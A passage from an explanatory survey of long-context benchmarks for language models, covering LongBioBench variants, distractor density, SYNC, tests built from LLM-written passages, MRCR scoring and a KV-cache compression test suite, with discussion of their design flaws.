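The paraphrases are a borderline case between templated and LLM-written text. Llama 3.1 8B wrote alternative wordings for each sentence pattern, people reviewed every one for clarity and ambiguity, and code then filled in the names and values as before. The model wrote the wordings once, in advance, without seeing anybody's record, so it could not get a fact wrong. People can review a list of patterns, but nobody could check a thousand separately written biographies for every prompt. Yang and colleagues rewrote sentences one at a time and kept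 them in the original order, after finding that the order had a negligible effect on scores.

Rewording leaves some literal overlap between the query and the needle. The query for the sample sentence, "Which city did [name] work in?", repeats the person's name and uses "work" where the needle has "worked". A model can still find the right person by matching the name, and then only has to choose among six sentences. The pronoun version is a bigger change because it turns each biography into a self-introduction that gives the name once, at the top, and uses "I" from then on. The sentence with the birthdate now looks like 1,276 others and contains nothing to connect it to the person in the query. The model has to find the name and then stay within that biography until it reaches the right sentence. Yang and colleagues consider this the hardest of their retrieval tasks.

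Differences in biography length complicate comparisons between versions. The paraphrase version has longer biographies, and so 15% fewer people for the model to confuse than the standard version. Comparing their scores will therefore tend to understate the effect of rewording. The pronoun version has the shortest biographies and 20% more people than the paraphrase version, so comparing those two will tend to overstate the effect of pronouns. Needle size may also favour the paraphrased biographies, since Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in the Haystack* that models have more trouble with smaller needles. A designer could remove most of the problem by using the same number of biographies in every version and accepting small differences in total length.

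### When the answer is missing

Yang and colleagues create the missing-answer version by deleting the sentence with the answer from each standard context. They instruct the model to reply "The answer is not explicitly stated" if it can't find an answer. Deleting one sentence is enough because the contexts are templated, whereas in an essay or a novel the same fact might survive in a passing remark elsewhere.

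Weak models tend to refuse every question once a task gets hard, so they would score very well on a test with only unanswerable questions. Yang and colleagues therefore ask each question twice, once with the sentence needed to answer it and once without. A model passes only if it answers correctly with the sentence and refuses without it, so a model that always refuses or always answers scores zero.

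A low score can therefore have two opposite causes, and a tester needs separate results for the two halves to tell them apart. The prompt may also make refusal harder than in ordinary use because, as in the standard version, the tester supplies the first words of the model's reply. If those words lead up to a value, as in "the hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is", the model has to refuse partway through a sentence that calls for an answer.

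### Scores on LongBioBench

Yang and colleagues first tested the tasks in contexts of 2,000 tokens, which hold about 15 biographies. Almost all models were nearly perfect on every task except one, which required finding two people with a given age difference. The questions themselves are therefore unlikely to be the cause of poor results in longer contexts.

The project's code page, *LongBio Benchmark*, gives an average score for each of three categories. Understanding covers the standard, paraphrase and pronoun versions, plus questions that each involve several people. Reasoning covers tasks such as comparing ages. Trustworthiness covers the missing-answer version and a task in which the model must cite the biography it used. The table shows some of these scores, in percent.

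| Model | Understanding, 64K | Understanding, 128K | Reasoning, 128K | Trustworthiness, 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | – | 98.0 | 66.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 96.3 | 91.7 | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 94.0 | 87.1 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 71.2 | 39.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.6 | 50.5 | 16.8 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 32.2 | 17.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.3 |

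These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o already scored close to the maximum in understanding. It did much worse in trustworthiness, where the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 34 points higher. Being good at finding facts evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing when a fact is missing or at citing where it found one.

The Llama models did well at 64,000 tokens and badly at 128,000, although the developer advertises a context window of 131,072 tokens. Performance dropped more for the larger Llama 3.1 model than for the smaller one.

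### Numbers may be easier to find

Some models did better at calculating the age difference between two people than at retrieving two facts, even though the calculation requires retrieving both ages first. Yang and colleagues suspected that these models find numbers more easily than words. They broke the retrieval scores down by attribute and found that InternLM3-8B, ProLong-8B and Qwen2.5-7B all did best on birthdates. Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version trained for longer contexts, did about equally well on every attribute and scored no higher on calculation than on retrieval.

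The breakdown is better evidence than the original comparison. The calculation prompts included two worked examples, while the retrieval prompts had none. The biographies with ages were also about 8% shorter. Either difference could have raised the calculation scores.

Even the breakdown doesn't rule out another explanation, that birthdates are easier because each biography contains only one date but two places, the birthplace and the working city. A model that has found the right biography could easily give the birthplace when asked for the working city, but it can hardly mistake anything else for the birthdate. A test with two dates per person, such as a birthdate and a graduation date, would help settle the matter. Until then, RULER's scores may overstate some models' abilities, because most of its needles contain numbers.

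### Distractor density

In LongBioBench's main results, as in RULER's distractor-only tasks, the number of distractors grows with the context. The number of standard biographies rises from 622 at 64,000 tokens to 1,249 at 128,000. Yang and colleagues call context length the main bottleneck, but the results in the table don't separate the effect of longer text from the effect of more competing people.

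To separate the effect of distractors from that of context length, Yang and colleagues kept the task and context length the same and changed the distractor density, which is the probability that a biography in the haystack includes the attribute in the question. If the question is about a hobby, a density of 25% means that about one biography in four mentions a hobby. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-1M on the age calculation and the pronoun version because its scores on those tasks were neither very high nor very low.

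The scores fell as the density rose, even though the context did not get longer. So at least part of the decline that testers usually attribute to length could come from the number of distractors. The effect of density was stronger in the calculation task than in the pronoun version. In the calculation task, the model also did worse when the needle was in the middle of the context. This pattern was weaker in the pronoun version, perhaps because that version was relatively easy for the model.

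This result comes from one model on two tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Density also measures only the number of distractors, and Chroma's experiments showed that some distractors do much more harm than others. LongBioBench draws its names at random, so few names in a context closely resemble the one in the query. A harder haystack would contain the distractors that a search system is most likely to confuse with the needle. *Haystack Engineering*, by Li, Fu and colleagues, builds such haystacks from the Wikipedia pages that several search systems rank highest for the question.

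### The same biographies among essays

Like Karpinska and colleagues, Yang and colleagues suspected that an out-of-place needle is easier to find. To test this, they moved the biographies containing the answers from their usual context into Paul Graham's essays. Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored higher with the essays, by 7.9% on standard retrieval and by 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks that involved finding more information. They conclude that models use the mismatch between needle and haystack as a shortcut, especially when a task is hard.

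But unlike the usual haystack, the essays also contain no other biographies. A model searching them for one person's hobby has almost nothing to confuse it with, while in LongBioBench there are more than a thousand other hobbies. The density experiment shows that removing distractors raises scores even when the surrounding text still matches. The gap could therefore come from the mismatch, the lack of distractors, or both.

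Separating the two would take four kinds of context:

| | No competing facts | Competing facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Surroundings match the needle** | biographies that leave out the attribute in the question | ordinary LongBioBench |
| **Surroundings don't match** | the needle's biography among essays | the needle's biography and many others, scattered among essays |

Yang and colleagues compared the top right of this table with the bottom left, so both factors changed together. Comparing contexts within a row would show the effect of competing facts, and comparing them within a column would show the effect of the mismatch. LongBioBench's code can already produce the top-left context if the distractor density is set to zero, and the bottom-right one would need only a little more programming. *SynthDocBench*, a test of how models read documents with images and complex layouts, varies each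 of its factors independently.

The growth of the gap is also weaker evidence than it looks. When a question asks for several facts, Yang and colleagues count the answer as right only if every fact is right, which magnifies small differences. Suppose a model finds each fact 100% of the time among essays and 92.1% of the time among biographies. If it has to find ten facts, and each success is independent, it will find all ten 100% of the time among essays and 44% of the time among biographies. The gap grows from 8 points to 56, although the surrounding text has the same effect on finding each fact. This can't account for a gap of 88.9%, but it could account for a good part of the increase.

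None of this means that essays are the better haystack. Scores on LongBioBench agree more closely with scores on HELMET, a set of more realistic tasks, than with scores on RULER. That may be because real documents contain many competing facts, because their parts belong together, or for some other reason.

### SYNC: different tasks on one context

PhantomWiki and LongBioBench mostly vary the context. *SYNC* (Cao, Zou and Wang, 2025) instead gives models several tasks on the same context, so any difference in scores must come from the tasks.

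One set of contexts describes a graph, a network of numbered nodes joined by one-way links. Each link has its own sentence, such as "There is a directed edge from Node 1 to Node 2." Cao and colleagues use repeated statements that a node has no link to itself as filler. These statements are true but add no information, because the prompt has already ruled out such links. The graphs have 10, 15 or 20 nodes, and longer contexts contain more filler but no more links. The model has to list the nodes that a given node links to, find the shortest path between two nodes, or find the longest path in the whole graph.

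The other set uses invented languages. The context contains word lists and dictionaries, for example from language A to B and from B to C. In one task, the model has to translate a phrase using one dictionary, and in another, using several dictionaries in turn. In a third task, letter coverage, it has to choose three words whose translations in all the languages begin with as many different letters as possible.

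| Task | GPT-4o, 64K | GPT-4o, 128K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 64K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 128K | Llama 3.3 70B, 64K | Llama 3.3 70B, 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked nodes | 93.3 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 11.3 |
| Shortest path | 77.3 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 46.0 | 8.0 |
| Longest path | 8.0 | 2.7 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| One dictionary | 78.0 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
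| Several dictionaries | 71.3 | 51.3 | 80.7 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Letter coverage | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Within each set, nearly every score falls from the simplest task to the hardest, but RULER's tasks don't always follow the expected order. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.8% at retrieving several values for one key, but 100% at variable tracking, which looks harder because the model has to follow a chain of assignments. The two tasks use different haystacks, so the scores don't show whether the task or the haystack made variable tracking easier for Gemini.

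With a shared context, a tester can also see which ability declines most as the text gets longer. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Gemini lost 11 points with one dictionary and 53 points with several. Some of the larger loss is expected, because each extra dictionary adds a chance of error. If each lookup independently succeeded 80% of the time, two in a row would succeed 64% of the time and six in a row 26%. Gemini's 27.3% is close to the figure for six, even though no translation needs more than six dictionaries and a third of the contexts have only two. It therefore probably had trouble keeping track of the intermediate results as well as looking them up.

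Llama 3.3 70B's score collapsed between the same two lengths as on LongBioBench. Cao and colleagues read the replies and found that models close to their maximum length often failed to follow the instructions and produced invalid answers. They suggest this happens because the models were trained on few very long texts. A simpler cause in some cases may be that the prompt didn't fit. The longest contexts have 131,072 tokens when counted with a Mistral model's tokenizer, and Llama's entire window is the same size. In either case, a score near zero doesn't show that the model searched the text and missed the answer.

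SYNC's sentences are much further from ordinary prose than LongBioBench's biographies. *L-CUBE* goes further and replaces language with sequences of numbers, in which the designer sets the exact strength of the long-range patterns. World knowledge doesn't help a model with these sequences, so researchers can use them to compare model architectures before training on real text. But the sequences have no wording to vary, so they can't be used to test whether a model would recognise a fact in an unfamiliar phrasing.

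## Passages written by a language model

A test built from templates contains only the wordings its designer thought of. A language model can easily supply thousands of others, with the pronouns, asides and changes of order found in ordinary prose. It can also get a fact wrong, which is why PhantomWiki uses templates. Designers who accept that risk usually first put the facts in a structured record, then have a model write prose from it and check that the prose states every fact and contradicts none. They take the queries and answers from the record, so an error in the prose can't change the answer key.

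Checking that an LLM-written passage states the recorded facts is the hard part. Suppose a program searches the passage about Henrike Doval for each recorded value. It finds "Leeds", "bookbinder" and "Porto" but not "night fishing", because the passage describes her fishing in the river until well past midnight. A program that requires every value to appear would reject this passage even though it states the fact, but would accept it if it instead contained "She never saw the point of night fishing", which denies the fact.

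### How much the writer decides

*Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) introduces SynthWiki, a test built from one-paragraph encyclopedia articles about invented people. GPT-3.5 makes up a name, a nationality and a job. A program then draws two of 20 question types, such as where the person went to school, and GPT-4 writes an article that answers both. GPT-4 makes up the answers as it writes, so no separate record exists to check the article against. After some cleaning, 500 articles yielded 990 questions. An article averages 165 tokens, and a context of 30,000 tokens holds about 180 articles, only one of them about the person in the question.

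GPT-4 also adds details that the questions don't cover. One SynthWiki article describes Amalia Varela, an Argentine economist who was born in Buenos Aires and supports the football team Racing Club. The questions cover her birthplace and her team, and GPT-4 added the rest, including a career as a government adviser. LongBioBench's code can set how many biographies in a context mention a hobby, but finding out how many SynthWiki articles mention a sports team requires going through them.

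The document generator in *LongZero*, which produces training material, restricts the model more. The model first writes a short specification with 8 to 14 fictional entities, the facts that connect them, four questions, and two or three distractor facts per question. At least two people must share a surname, and at least two organisations must have similar names. The model then assigns the facts to eight documents, such as an obituary, a podcast transcript and a regulatory filing, and writes each one separately. Each prompt lists the facts to state exactly once and up to 15 facts from other documents to leave out. The second list should keep the evidence for a question spread over several documents, but it also shows the model facts it would not otherwise see while writing that document. Each document should be at least 2,400 words long, and the model fills most of that length with details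 it invents.

RECON, the set of fictional case files, forbids such additions. Moharir and colleagues give the writer one log entry at a time, with its facts, date and a style guide for that kind of entry. The writer may not add business names, exact times, sums of money, quotations or phone numbers. If the prose fails an automatic comparison with the record, the writer redoes the entry with instructions on what to correct. About 800 entries make up a case file of roughly 100,000 tokens. The prompt also requires the writer to call every person by their full name. This makes the prose easier to check but gives up one of the reasons for using a language model, because a reader can find a person by matching the name, as in LongBioBench's standard version, without having to work out who a pronoun refers to.

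A language model can also write passages that differ in whether they are true. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each question about a real news event, all of similar length and in the style of a news report. One supports the right answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open. A model therefore can't identify the false passage by its length or tone. The events are real because the test measures whether a model relies on a passage over its own knowledge.

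*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses prose written by people, which a language model only helps to change. It takes the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaces the names, dates and numbers with fictitious ones. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, and a program chose the new numbers. Rules keep events in order and ensure that related numbers still add up, as in a report of fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead. Each article has 12 questions and ten fictitious versions, so a tester can ask the same question about the real text and each altered version.

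### Errors that the checks miss

*LongZero*'s program keeps a question only if the answer, or an accepted variant of it, appears word for word in the documents. It doesn't check for the other facts needed to reach the answer, so it can keep a question even if the writer left out a step. It also can't detect contradictions. For one question, about the year Enrico Vittori first used a medicine called Soleil Tincture, the reference answer is 1897. The documents mention 1897, but they also describe him using it in 1890 and 1896. The writer was following the specification, also written by a language model, which included the earlier dates as distractors.

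*LongZero* has a second filter, which removed this question. The model answers each question up to four times, and the program discards the question if the answers are all right or all wrong. All four answers about Vittori disagreed with the reference. But the filter kept a question about who founded a railway company, for which one document names Demetrios Kostas and another names Anastasia Kostas. The model gave each name once, so the question looked usefully difficult and went into the training set. A filter that keeps questions with mixed answers will tend to keep questions with this defect, because the model can find support for either answer in the text.

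Test designers can't simply copy that filter, because a test that drops every question a model fails will overstate how well the model does. With Qwen3-4B as both writer and reader, the model answered 69.3% of the questions correctly every time and 13.0% incorrectly every time. Many of the questions it always got wrong were defective, but some were presumably just hard.

The measured error rates for LLM-written material concern different things, so they don't rank the designs.

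| Test | What was checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SynthWiki | samples of scored replies | about 2% of correct answers marked wrong |
| RECON | 200 questions, three annotators each | 20 not rated faithful, 8 ambiguous, no wrong reference answers |
| MemoReason | all 1,200 drafted questions and answers | almost half needed changes |
| FutureBench | 200 verdicts by the model judge | a second model judge disagreed on 8% |

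RECON has the most thorough audit of finished prose. Engineering students answered 200 questions, each from the log entries that support it, and their majority answer agreed with the reference on 173. Other students from the same group reviewed the remaining 27 and attributed 20 to annotator error and seven to ambiguity. So even where the prose strayed from the record, it apparently did not change the answers. However, the annotators saw only about four of the roughly 800 entries in the case file for each question, so they could not have noticed if an entry elsewhere contradicted the answer.

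Claude Opus 4.6 had a harder task in *MemoReason* than rewording a record, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The model had to mark every name and number in a real text, write the replacement rules, and draft the questions. Tighidet and colleagues also counted any human change to a question or answer, which may include small ones. The 15 annotators still spent about 200 hours on 100 documents, which is too long for this method to be used for contexts with thousands of passages.

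A later experiment limits how many of SynthWiki's questions could be bad. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 7B on contexts of 28,000 tokens, or about 166 articles. (An automated research system ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper, which the human authors then reviewed.) With the articles in random order, the model scored 72.8%. The program then measured how much attention the model paid to each article as it began to answer, and moved the articles with the most attention to the end. After five rounds, the model scored 95.5%. At most about 4.5% of the questions could therefore have had unclear articles or correct answers marked as errors. Most of the original failures were due to the article's position, because its wording never changed.

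*FutureBench* may have a less visible problem. Its program checks that the true passage contains the right answer, that the false passage contains only the planted one, and that the third passage contains neither. But as Lai and Huang point out, a passage can contain an answer without supporting it, or imply an answer without naming it. Their results give some reason to worry. On events too recent for the models to know, four of the six models gave the planted answer from a false passage more often than the right answer from a true one, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Passages matched in length and style should be about equally easy to read, but perhaps the invented answers are simpler than the real ones, or some true passages state their answer less clearly. Lai and Huang collected no human judgments, so the cause is unknown.

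### Harder reading, easier guessing

Moharir and colleagues measured how much harder prose is for models to use than the structured data behind it. They gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only the entries needed for each question, so there was nothing irrelevant to search through. The models averaged 58.9% when the entries were structured data and 38.4% when they were prose.

Some of that drop in scores may come from information missing from the prose, such as links between events that are explicit in the structured data. Another result suggests that the prose also gained information. On the simplest questions, which cover the order and timing of events, the best score was 35.3% with the prose case files and 23.5% with the structured version. Moharir and colleagues attribute this gap to relevant narrative detail that the structured version leaves out. That explanation is hard to reconcile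 with the rule that the model writing the prose may only reword the record.

Unplanned clues can make a question easier. The article on Amalia Varela mentions Argentina or "Argentine" four times, so a model that fails to retrieve her birthplace could still correctly guess Buenos Aires from her nationality. Asking the question with no context wouldn't expose this clue, because it is in the passage. A better check would delete the sentence with the answer and ask again, as LongBioBench does. Even that is awkward in flowing prose, because other sentences can also point to the answer. The article says that Varela's football team is based in her birth city, so a model could still infer the answer from background knowledge of where Racing Club plays.

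The article and its question also share wording. The question asks for the name of Varela's "favorite sports team", and the article ends by mentioning "her favorite sports team". GPT-4 wrote the article to answer the question and apparently reused its phrase. This restores some of the literal overlap that LLM-written prose was supposed to remove.

Overlap can also arise when a model writes the query from the passage. In *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, Ren (2026) had a model write 3,185 clinical questions, each from one excerpt of medical guidelines. Ren warns that such questions tend to repeat the excerpt's phrasing, which gives embedding-based search systems an artificial advantage in finding it, but doesn't correct for the effect or measure it. *LongZero* reduces the problem by writing the question before the documents and describing people instead of naming them, as in "the founder of the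 magazine's parent press".

Language models also tend to repeat words and names. GPT-4 calls Varela "renowned", her city "bustling" and her support for the team "unwavering", and a context with 180 such articles has less variety than 180 human authors would produce. *LongZero* bans a list of overused names in its prompt, including Voss, Elara and NexTech. Repeated surnames add unplanned distractors to the context, which make some questions harder than others for no recorded reason.

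Invented names may themselves lower scores. Gu and colleagues found that models did at least as well on renamed documents as on the originals when the documents were in the prompt. But in *MemoReason*, Tighidet and colleagues found that all nine models scored lower on the fictitious versions when questions only required finding a stated fact. The drops ranged from 1.9 to 9.3 points and were statistically significant for six models. The sentences are otherwise the same, so machine-written prose can't be the reason. Models may have remembered some answers about famous topics. On similar questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacement, the drop was at most 3.3 points, which fits that explanation. Tighidet and colleagues replaced dates and numbers as well as names, and chose topics that models know well, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Gu and colleagues.

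### Reading prose from the same model family

A model might read text more easily if a related model wrote it. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of long-context tests that includes model-generated conversations, lists this as a possible bias but doesn't test it. If the effect exists, a test written by GPT-5.1 would favor OpenAI's models, and the ranking would depend partly on which model wrote the passages.

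Moharir and colleagues tested the idea directly by having models from four families each write case files for RECON. They also ran the test on three of these models. The table shows how much better each of the three did on case files from its own family than on the others.

| Model | Difference in accuracy (points) | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | +1.3 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.3 | 0.32 |
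| Llama 3.3 70B | −5.7 | 0.47 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Moharir and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic advantage, but the test could have missed a large one. There are only 24 case files, or six per family if they were divided evenly, and some are much harder than others. The average score of the eight models that read the full text ranged from 2.6% on one case to 31.6% on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy over all cases was 22.4%, so an advantage of 13.3 points would matter a great deal if it were real. Having every family write up the same 24 records would be a much better test, because differences in difficulty between cases would cancel out.

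There is related evidence about search systems. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 of them on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with LLM-written versions of the same content. The five systems trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages consistently ranked the LLM-written versions higher. The other eight had mixed preferences. LLM-written text was also more predictable, as measured by perplexity:

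perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A lower value means that the model predicted the text better.

This evidence is indirect because search systems rank passages rather than answer questions, and because Huang and colleagues trace much of the preference to the training examples. They found that relevant passages in the training data also tended to be more predictable, so the systems could learn to rank passages higher for being predictable. The result matters most for tests in which a search system selects the passages, since an LLM-written needle among human-written documents might rank higher because of its style.

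Until someone runs a better test, the easiest precaution is to have the passages written by a model from a family that isn't being tested. *FutureBench* used Gemini 3 Flash to write its passages and tested six models, none of them from the Gemini family. However, it also used Gemini to judge the replies, so the same model influenced both the passages and the scores.

### MRCR: many answers to the same request

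Most of these problems arise because the prose has to state a fact correctly. Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) avoids them by making the piece of writing itself the answer. In a long conversation, a user asks for many short pieces, such as poems, riddles and emails, and repeats some of the requests. There might be eight poems about tigers, scattered among pieces in other forms or on other subjects. At the end, the user asks for an exact copy of the fifth one. Because code assembles the conversation, the correct poem can be identified by its position, without anyone checking what the poems say.

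The phrase "poem about tigers" matches eight pieces, so a model that finds them all and guesses has a one-in-eight chance of picking the fifth. A model doesn't have to understand the poems, though, because it can count the requests and copy the reply to the fifth. MRCR therefore tests whether a model can keep track of order among similar pieces and copy accurately. It reveals little about whether a model would recognise a fact in unfamiliar wording.

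*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) traces MRCR to Reid and colleagues and lists OpenAI's version among the popular tests based on it. A conversation can contain two, four or eight similar pieces of writing. In an example from *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), there are two formal letters about planning, and the model is asked for the first. MRCR is now a standard part of major model releases, according to *ACC* (2026). One reason is that older tests have become too easy. Sabiá-4's developer added MRCR because most current models score above 98% on needle-in-a-haystack, according to *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026).

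The model must begin its reply with a random string given in the request. A reply without the string scores zero. Otherwise the score is the similarity between the rest of the reply and the correct piece, as calculated by SequenceMatcher, a tool in the Python programming language:

similarity = 2*M* / *T*

*M* is the number of characters in matching stretches, taken in order, and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. An exact copy scores 1.

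This measure suits copying but would be a poor choice for short facts. If the reference is "night fishing", the wrong answer "night cycling" scores 0.69, because both have 13 characters and nine of them match ("night", the space and "ing"). The correct answer "fishing at night" scores only 0.48, because the order differs and only "fishing" matches. In texts of 200 characters or more, SequenceMatcher by default disregards very common characters when it looks for the start of a match, which should reduce the credit for copying the wrong poem.

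An average MRCR score can be higher than the share of questions answered correctly, because a wrong piece may earn partial credit. OpenAI's scores for the longest conversations are 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. If those are average similarities and a wrong piece earns 0.2, the models copied the right piece about 67% and 95% of the time. If a wrong piece earns nothing, the shares equal the scores.

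Practice at MRCR alone may not help a model much with other long texts. In one experiment, *LongZero* trained Qwen3-4B only on MRCR-style conversations that the model had written itself. Its average score on five other long-context benchmarks fell from 54.7 to 53.9. Training on the multi-document questions as well raised it to 57.4.

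## A suite that uses both kinds: testing compressed memory

In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) introduce a suite of seven datasets to find out how much of its stored memory of a text a model can lose before it starts to invent answers. The suite uses both templated and LLM-written passages, whereas PhantomWiki contains only templated ones and SynthWiki only LLM-written ones.

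### The key-value cache

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a key and a value for every token. Both are lists of numbers. The key determines how much attention later tokens pay to this one, and the value is the information they take from it. A later token has a list of its own, *q*, which the model compares with the earlier keys. The result is a weighted sum of the earlier values:

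output = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of a key. The weights *a*ᵢ add up to 1. Each layer has several heads that do this in parallel, so one head can attend to a name while another attends to a date.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes its reply. The model therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for every new token. The size of the cache is

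bytes = 2 × *B* × *S* × *L* × *H* × *D* × *b*

for *B* texts of *S* tokens each, in a model with *L* layers, *H* key-value heads per layer, *D* numbers per key or value, and *b* bytes per number. The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, eight key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 128 KiB in the cache. A context of 124,000 tokens needs 15.14 GiB (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, *KV²*, 2026), about as much memory as the model's parameters. A company serving many users needs a cache for each one. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at up to 330 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters that handles eight texts of 128,000 tokens at once.

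Developers can shrink the cache by storing each number with fewer bits, or by evicting (deleting) the entries that seem least useful. An entry is one token's key and value in one head of one layer, so a token can lose its entry in one head and keep it in another. Many eviction methods score each entry by how much attention it received from recent tokens, on the assumption that it will stay equally important. That assumption usually holds. When Feng and colleagues evicted half of the entries during a summarisation task, the rest held 92% of the total importance on average, but only 34% at the worst step.

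### Compressing before the question arrives

Question-aware compression uses the question to decide which entries to keep, while question-agnostic compression uses only the text. The latter approach is harder, but it suits a system that stores a document once and then answers many people's questions about it. With question-aware compression, as *TaskPress* (2026) points out, such a system must either keep the full cache and make a compressed copy for each question, which saves no storage, or reread the whole text each time, which is slow.

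In *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much six eviction methods gain when the prompt includes the question before compression. They ran each method with and without the question there, on RULER contexts of about 8,000 tokens, and compared it with the best of three simple rules, such as keeping only the start and the most recent part of the text. SnapKV, a widely used method, scores entries by the attention they receive from the last 64 tokens of the prompt, and a question at the end of the prompt makes up much of those 64 tokens. SnapKV beat the best simple rule by 13.2 points when the question was included before compression and lost to it by 6.6 when it wasn't. A test that puts the question in the prompt before compressing can therefore make SnapKV look far better than it would be in a system that reuses its caches.

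Ananthanarayanan and colleagues tested both settings, but their scoring method, Expected Attention, makes little use of the question. It estimates how much attention each entry is likely to receive from future tokens. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, seeing the question improved Expected Attention's result by only 2.4 points, compared with 19.8 for SnapKV. A small difference between the two settings in the seven-dataset suite would therefore be weak evidence about question-aware compression in general.

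### The seven datasets

Each context holds a single passage. The longest contexts average about 1,100 words, around 1% of the length of the longest in RULER or LongBioBench.

| Dataset | Text | Words per passage | Queries per passage | Passages | Failure it should expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base task | LLM-written | 175 ± 25 | 6 | 200 | losing one of a few closely linked facts |
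| Knowledge manipulation | templated | 32 | 13 | 4,000 | a bias towards evicting certain kinds of fact |
| Multi presence | LLM-written | 500 ± 100 | 10 | 100 | confusing repeated mentions of the same thing |
| Multi entity | LLM-written | 500 ± 100 | 10 | 100 | losing the links between several related things |
| Long context | LLM-written | 1,100 ± 200 | 10 | 100 | failing to connect distant parts of a passage |
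| Coreference | templated | 44 | 9 | 8,000 | inventing an answer when there isn't one |
| Hops | LLM-written | 1,100 ± 20 | 16 | 100 | breaking a chain of linked facts |

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues use templates to keep differences in wording from affecting the result, and a language model to get more varied and realistic text. The templated biographies in the knowledge manipulation set give a person's birthdate, university, occupation and city in short fixed sentences. For the base task, they prompt a language model to write a passage with invented names and at least four facts tied directly to its subject, then six questions with answers. Some questions name the subject and ask for a fact, and others give the fact and ask for the subject.

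The language model writes both the passage and the answer key, whereas RECON takes its answers from a record that existed before the prose was written. A validation step is supposed to confirm that the passage states each answer, but it cannot guarantee that each question has only one correct answer.

Some invented names also leave the real person or place recognizable. One passage describes Gonzalo Batistuta, an Argentine forward, and asks for his nationality. A model that has read about the real footballer Gabriel Batistuta could guess the answer. Another asks which nationalist was held in a prison on the Andaman Islands. The prison's name is made up, but the answer, Vinayak Damodar Savarkar, is a real person who was imprisoned on those islands. This is a particular problem in a compression test, because a model can answer such questions correctly even after the system has deleted the evidence.

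A simpler flaw in the templated biographies is that some questions contain their own answers. One asks "What is Cora Delaine's first name?" and another asks for Xena Bell's last name. If each biography comes with one question of each type, about 15% of the 52,000 questions in that set can be answered without the passage.

### Scores with the full cache

The paper tests five models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, and the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. It scores answers by F1 over tokens from Llama 3's tokenizer rather than whole words. The table gives F1, in percent, for two of the models with nothing evicted and the questions not given in advance.

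| Dataset | Text | Words | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge manipulation | templated | 32 | 91.3 | 92.2 |
| Coreference | templated | 44 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| Base task | LLM-written | 175 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Multi entity | LLM-written | 500 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Multi presence | LLM-written | 500 | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| Long context | LLM-written | 1,100 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Hops | LLM-written | 1,100 | 31.5 | 27.1 |

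In the question-aware setting, the prompt lists all the questions about a passage before the passage, with a note that the model will have to answer one of them. This lowered Llama's coreference score from 75.6 to 60.9 and Qwen's from 78.9 to 52.0. Qwen's scores on the other six datasets changed by less than two points.

The coreference set includes questions with the wrong pronoun. If the passage is about Julian Foster, who "is male", a question about what "she" does for a living has the reference answer "I don't know". These scores are with the full cache, so the list of questions must have caused the drop, not compression. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest instead that compressing with the questions in view makes models commit to an answer too early. Perhaps a model that sees a question on a list of possible questions assumes that the passage answers it. To test this, one could add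 a line to the prompt saying that some questions have no answer.

### Why the templated biographies score higher

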